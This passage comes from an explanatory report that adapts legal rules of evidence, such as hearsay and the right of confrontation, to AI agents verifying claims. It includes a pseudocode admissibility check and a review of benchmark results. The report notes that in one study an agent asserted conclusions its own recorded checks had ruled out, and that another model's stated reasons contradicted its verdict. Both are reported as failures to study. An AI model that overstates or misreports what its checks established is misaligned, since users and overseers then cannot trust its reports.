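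The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Welton explains that under the Court's earlier approach, prosecutors could use an untested statement if it carried enough "indicia of reliability". *Crawford* replaced this test for "testimonial" statements, which later cases define mainly as those made for use in a prosecution. Prosecutors can now use such a statement only if the person who made it testifies, or if that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. The Court described the right to confront witnesses as a guarantee of a particular procedure, not of reliable evidence.

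The right to confront one's accuser exists partly for accuracy, since cross-examination exposes mistakes. But Welton also stresses dignity and fairness. The accused gets to look the accuser in the eye, and the accuser must take responsibility for the accusation. The rule against character evidence may have a similar basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's past conduct can be relevant to what they did on a particular day, and that the law may bar the inference on moral grounds.

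Another aim is for the public to accept verdicts. The encyclopedia describes a theory that a court can claim better access to the facts if it has heard from the original witness. The court also runs less risk that the person whose words settled the case will later deny having said them.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, uses an example to separate belief from punishment. He imagines that a friend who is the police commissioner says in confidence that Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's crime. The statement is strong evidence, since anyone who heard it would be foolish to go and insult Wilkinsen. Yet a court will not imprison Wilkinsen on the commissioner's word. Yudkowsky argues that if courts did this, they might catch many real criminals at first, but over time the power would attract corruption, real crime bosses would hide better,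 and a growing share of prisoners would be innocent.

The argument concerns a policy rather than a single case. One reader replied that the commissioner's word is believable partly because nobody can be sent to prison on the basis of it. Similarly, clerks' notes of what contractors say about pumps may be fairly reliable while nobody depends on them. If agents in thousands of buildings begin to certify pumps based on such notes, contractors will have a new reason to say "passed". A likelihood ratio measured before the change would then be too high.

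The constitutional right applies only to criminal prosecutions, so an agent that doubts a log violates nobody's rights. The reasons behind the right matter, however, when the agent's conclusion harms a particular person. If the contractor has filed false reports before, the agent should use that fact in deciding whether to recheck the log, since rechecking does the contractor no harm. Advising the manager to withhold payment for fraud could harm an innocent contractor. Suppose agents accuse 200 contractors, each with a well-founded 95% probability of fraud. About ten of them will be innocent, and those ten may know something that would clear them, such as the location of the missing test sheet. Every accused contractor should therefore see the evidence and have a chance to answer before anything happens to them, and a person should make the decision. These protections matter more when the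 consequence is more serious and harder to undo, however confident the agent is.

### Exceptions that depend on human psychology

Courts admit some hearsay because of the speaker's state of mind. Rule 803(2) covers excited utterances, which are statements about a startling event made under the stress of the excitement it caused. The theory is that a shocked person has no chance to invent a lie. Rule 804(b)(2) covers dying declarations, which are statements made by someone who believed they were about to die, about the cause of their expected death. Courts may admit these in homicide prosecutions and civil cases if the speaker can't testify. Judges traditionally reasoned that nobody would want to lie just before dying.

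Both theories are doubtful even for people. The drafters of the federal rules acknowledged the criticism that excitement also impairs observation. A dying person may be confused or want revenge.

For a model they don't work at all. If a sub-agent writes "URGENT: the pump has failed!", the capital letters may come from its instructions or from the style of its training data. Nobody has shown that a model which produces alarmed text is less able to produce a false statement. An agent whose session is about to end has no comparable reason to become more truthful either. (A tenant's text message saying "water everywhere, the pump just blew" remains an excited utterance by the tenant, even if the agent reads it through a tool.)

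An agent could use a source's measured reliability in place of these exceptions. The person testing the sub-agent needs to measure how often it reports a pass for pumps that passed and how often it does so for pumps that failed, because a sub-agent that always reported a pass would be right about every working pump. Suppose it reads 300 logs of each kind and reports a pass for 285 of the pumps that passed and 6 of those that failed. Its report of a pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02, or about 48. Even with no false passes among the 300 failed pumps, the tester could be 95% confident only that the false-pass rate was below about 1%.

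The tester can also check whether circumstances such as an exact quotation, the same answer in a new session, or high stated confidence make a report more reliable. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. High confidence was a useful signal, but only 27.6% of the judgements reached that level. The tester would still have to measure whether a given model's stated confidence is equally informative.

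Such figures go out of date in a way that the legal exceptions don't. A new version of the model or a new kind of log needs a new test. The test also assumes that its logs resemble the ones the agent will encounter, which stops being true if a contractor learns what wording the sub-agent accepts.

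## An admissibility check applied to one trace

The rules that still make sense outside a courtroom can form one routine, which the pump agent or its software could run before answering. The combination is original to this report, and nobody has tested it as a whole, although researchers have tested several of its parts.

### The procedure

The check gives each claim one of four permitted uses. From strongest to weakest, the agent may assert the claim as fact, attribute it to a named first-hand source, hedge it as unconfirmed, or only assume it. Under "assume only", the agent holds the claim as a hypothesis and can't use it to support an answer. The first three uses come from the answer policy that Jiao and colleagues used in LaunderBench. In the pseudocode below, a route is one complete way of supporting a claim.

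```
CHECK(claim):
    record where the claim came from
    list the routes that support it, replacing notes with their sources
    merge routes that lead back to the same origin
    return the strongest GRADE(route), or ASSUME if there is no route

GRADE(route):
    if it starts from unsourced recall, or from an item that
    fails authentication: return ASSUME
    if it is an inference:
        if the step does not follow: return ASSUME
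        return the weakest CHECK(premise) among its premises
    follow the report back, link by link, to an observation
    if a link is missing or has no reason behind it: return HEDGE
    if it depends on one observer's word alone: return ATTRIBUTE
    return ASSERT

to answer: run CHECK on each claim the answer depends on
           and state none of them more strongly than its result
if a premise fails later: withdraw its dependents and CHECK them again
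```

Each route to a conclusion needs all of its premises, so it can be no stronger than the weakest one. If there are several routes, the agent uses the best. When the agent passes a claim on, it should keep the claim's origin and permitted use attached, much like the provenance records in Cao and Dou's experiment. The last step is ordinary truth maintenance.

### The five lines

Suppose that the agent reopens the scan and finds the serial number of the manager's pump at the top of the page, which the original trace doesn't show. The check then gives these results:

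| Line | Claim | Finding | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The pump's log contains the clerk's entry | The text matches the scan, and the serial number matches the pump | Assert |
| (b) | The pump passed a test on 12 May 2025 | Keeping the log is the clerk's job, but nothing shows that the person who spoke to the clerk saw the test | Hedge |
| (c) | The pump was certified in May 2025 | The note's source has "passed", and a pass doesn't establish that anyone issued a certificate | Assume only |
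| (d) | Two sources confirm the test | Both copied the log, so there is still one origin | Withdraw; (b) stays at hedge |
| (e) | The certificate runs to May 2027 | The arithmetic is right, but the certificate and the 24-month term are both assumptions | Assume only |

The agent originally answered yes. It may now tell the manager something like this: "I can't confirm that the pump is certified. Its maintenance log records a contractor's report that it passed a test on 12 May 2025, but I found no certificate or test sheet. Two other pages mention the test, but those mentions were copied from the log." The agent may add that a 24-month certificate from that date would run to May 2027, as long as it makes clear that this applies only if such a certificate was issued.

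Searching for the certificate is the only lookup that would change this answer. A test sheet could strengthen line (b), but the agent still wouldn't know whether anyone had issued a certificate. The regulation that sets the term would settle whether it is 24 months, but line (e) would still depend on the missing certificate. A certificate that gives the serial number and both dates would resolve both (c) and (e), and the agent would no longer need the contractor's word or its own memory.

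The certificate also differs from the log entry because issuing it makes the pump certified. The agent therefore only has to establish that the certificate is genuine, covers this pump and is still in force. (Courts similarly don't treat the words of a contract as hearsay when the dispute is over what the parties agreed.) Failing to find a certificate would be much weaker evidence that the pump is uncertified, unless the agent had searched a register known to be complete.

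### Where the weakest-premise rule goes wrong

The rule that a conclusion can be put to no stronger use than its weakest premise allows is easy to apply because it requires no probabilities. It would have stopped the agent from turning a doubtful note into a firm expiry date. But the rule can be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

A rule that lets an agent assert any claim at least 95% probable is too lenient when a conclusion has many premises. Suppose a manager asks whether all twenty pumps on a site are certified, and the agent has a record for each pump that makes its certification 98% probable. The rule lets the agent assert each of the twenty claims and, from them, that all twenty pumps are certified. But the probability that all twenty are certified is only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they aren't.

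One remedy is to divide the tolerated error equally among the premises. If the tolerated error is 5% and there are twenty pumps, the claim about each pump can have an error probability of at most 0.25%. By Adams's bound, the conclusion is then at least 95% probable, however the errors are related.

The rule is too strict when independent routes lead to the same conclusion. If the probability that a pump passed starts at 50%, a record with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to 90%, which is below the 95% threshold. A second, independent record with the same ratio raises it to 81/82, or about 98.8%. Under the rule, the agent grades each route separately and uses only the better one, so it still can't assert that the pump passed. An agent could make an exception for routes with independent origins, but it would have to establish the independence first, because line (d) would otherwise have qualified.

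### Deciding in advance what counts

An agent that decides what counts as proof after reading the evidence may settle for whatever it has found. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that fixes the acceptable evidence before any checking begins. In its example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. If the curator's review is missing, an agent might accept the report anyway, or settle for a weaker conclusion without trying the link.

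PRIME stores the alternative routes to each conclusion, and a program separate from the agent records the result of every check. That program rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete route. It also shows the agent which unchecked items could still justify a stronger conclusion, and can check them itself if the agent stops early.

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The model was Qwen2.5-32B. The score rewards stronger conclusions, provided the source records support them:

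| Set-up | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the requirements and its own results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusing unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, also directing the agent to useful checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 (the maximum) |

Showing the agent the requirements doubled the rate of unjustified conclusions, partly because it reached a conclusion far more often. But in 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its own recorded checks had ruled out every route to it. Refusal alone solved that problem but lowered the score, because agents stopped before finding what they needed.

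The zeros are less surprising given that the rules in PRIME were also the standard for scoring and the checks always returned the true values, so the gate could not let an unjustified conclusion through. The guarantee also assumes a fixed list of conclusions, a program that records results faithfully, and an answer printed from templates that can't overstate the finding. It covers only whether the recorded checks justify a conclusion under the rules, not whether the rules or the recorded results are correct.

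In a test with less convenient rules, a model wrote the requirements from a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results. On 600 registrations, PRIME went beyond an independent tracker's verdict in 3.2% of cases. A scripted run on 1,999 registrations produced 70 such errors, 55 of which involved a deadline extension that the model had left out of the rules.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write the routes or check the ones a model writes. Running them took little work, at 3.6 record fields per task for the full version of PRIME and 3.1 for the informed agent. Khosravi and Huo also concede that an ordinary script is a workable alternative when the checks are exact and everyone knows where the evidence is.

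The manager could first have written down that the pump would count as certified only if it had a genuine certificate with the right serial number, in force on the date in question. No entry in a maintenance log could then have met that requirement.

### Can a model be the gatekeeper?

Software can compare quotations and apply the weakest-premise rule, but a model will usually have to decide whether "passed" supports "certified", or whether an answer depends on a report being true. Khosravi and Huo replaced some of the exact checks with a model's reading of a text. On 240 tasks, PRIME then reached unjustified conclusions 4.6% of the time, no better than the 4.2% for an informed agent with no gate. The rate fell to 0.8% when a second judgment had to agree with the first. This took 1.2 extra model calls per task and lowered the score slightly, from 57.5 to 55.1.

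The most direct test of a model's rulings on evidence is the hearsay task in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Each item describes a piece of evidence and what a party wants to prove with it, and the model must classify the evidence as hearsay or not. For example, if Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed the bank, his remark is not hearsay when offered to prove that Arthur knew English. The task leaves out the exceptions to the hearsay rule. Of the 94 test items, 53 are not hearsay, so a model that always answered "not hearsay" would score 56%.

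Two groups tested recent models on parts of this set and then tried to improve on the results. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had the model extract the facts and used fixed code to apply the definition. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, gave the model written rules and revised the rules twice after studying the model's errors.

| Source | Items | Model | Model alone | With the added method |
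|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 47 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| Simpson and colleagues | 47 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | Not reported |
| Simpson and colleagues | 47 | GPT-5.4 | 85.1% | Not reported |
| Zha and colleagues | 64 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Zha and colleagues | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 93.8% |

Even 85% accuracy isn't enough for a gatekeeper working alone. If an answer depends on ten rulings and each has an independent 85% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 20% of the time.

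The improvements look large but should be discounted somewhat. Simpson and colleagues work for the company that makes their system, and they adjusted it while they could see all the test items. Their method raised Opus 4.7's score by only 3.2 points on the full set of 94 items. Zha and colleagues' first revision overcorrected, lowering accuracy on statements not offered for their truth by 36 to 50 points. Their second revision recovered most of that loss.

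Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested a similar division of labour with eleven models in December 2025. On hearsay, it raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed hearsay and false alarms, from 73.2 to 75.9, a gain that could be due to chance. Results were almost the same whether code or the model applied the definition to the extracted facts. The hard part seems to be interpreting the facts, such as deciding what a statement is supposed to prove, which fixed code can't help with.

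Newer models may do better on hearsay, but progress on LegalBench as a whole has been slow. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking of 13 October, Claude Fable 5 was first at 88.56%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.03%.

A gatekeeper should also give the same ruling however the question is worded. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested this in September with nine open models. They turned the 94 hearsay items into 5,638 yes-or-no questions, about 60 per item. Some questions named the right category and others a wrong one, and half of all the questions were phrased in the negative, such as "This is not A, correct?" Across hearsay and the other subjects in the test, the models averaged 52% to 61% on the yes-or-no questions, and no model got every version of even one item right.

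That last standard is very demanding. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each wording right would get all 60 right only about 55% of the time. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. Kim and colleagues also didn't report hearsay separately, so the result is better evidence that wording can change a model's answer than of how well models rule on hearsay.

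*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) found a smaller effect in newer models. The models judged whether helpers in support conversations had followed certain rules, each written in pairs of wordings with the same meaning, such as a positive and a negative version. Six low-cost models changed their verdicts between such wordings in 11% to 15% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in at most 3.5%, although nearly a tenth of its verdicts were missing. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that a counsellor had summarized the conversation, then ruled that the counsellor had broken a rule requiring a summary. Someone who read only its reasons would have thought the ruling was right.

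Using a separate model as auditor doesn't remove the problem either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested one set-up in which one model argued for a claim, another challenged it and a third audited their findings. The auditor admitted only 48% of 531 proposed findings, yet 23% of the 166 certificates the process issued were wrong.

So a model can do part of the gatekeeper's job if somebody limits what it decides. Asking it "Does this page contain a certificate number?" and letting code apply the rule to the answer is safer than asking it "Is this evidence admissible?" The question should be phrased positively and fixed in advance. If the ruling matters, the software can also ask the question in the negative and hold the claim back if the answers conflict.

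### What the check costs

An agent that works backwards from its answer can skip checking most of its trace. If a trace contains 400 claims and the answer depends on 12 of them, checking only those 12 at four steps per claim takes 48 steps instead of 1,600. The weakest-premise rule can reduce the work further. Once the agent finds that certification is only an assumption and that no certificate is available, it needn't research the 24-month term, because the expiry date can't be rated higher than "assume only".

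The check can do more harm by wrongly excluding true claims than by adding the extra steps it requires. *TenetBench* (2026) provides an example from ethics reviews, where a model had to quote the part of an answer that broke a professional code. A search for the exact words accepted 62% of 1,343 quotations. Of the 506 it rejected, 288 differed only in formatting, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 were absent from the answer. Removing the formatting before the comparison would allow the 288 to pass. The shortened quotations need a closer look because the missing words may matter.

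Withholding an answer has a price too. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a cost of L, and a refusal to answer an answerable question a cost of C. A model that is right with probability p should then answer if

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

In the earlier example, a wrong yes about the pump was nine times as bad as a right yes was good, and silence had no penalty, so the agent needed to be 90% sure to say yes. If a right yes is worth 1 and silence has a penalty of 2, the value Lei and colleagues mainly use, the threshold drops to 70%. An agent that is 75% sure should then say yes if its only alternative is silence. But it can also give the hedged answer about the log, which gives the manager most of the useful information, so not saying yes does much less harm.

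More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at refusing questions it shouldn't answer. Lei and colleagues compared four models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but their rate of refusing questions they should have refused fell by 9 to 24 points.

Whether a check is worth running depends on what will happen if the answer is wrong. Let p be the probability that the unchecked answer is right, d the share of wrong answers that the check blocks, and w the share of right answers that it blocks by mistake. If the check costs k, a blocked answer costs R and a wrong answer that gets through costs L, the check is worth running when

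(1 − p)dL > k + [(1 − p)d + pw]R.

Suppose the agent is 75% sure of its yes, and the check costs $2 and blocks 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Whenever it blocks an answer, the manager orders an early pump test for $300. The right-hand side is then $84.50, of which $82.50 is for pump tests. The left-hand side is 0.2L, so the check pays for itself only if a wrong yes would cost more than about $420.

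If a routine test is due next month, it will reveal a wrong yes, which might cost $200, so the check isn't worth running. If the manager is going to cancel that test because of the answer, the mistake could go unnoticed for a year. If the expected loss is then $5,000, the check costs $84.50 and prevents $1,000 of losses on average. The agent often won't know which case applies, but it can ask the manager what the answer is for.
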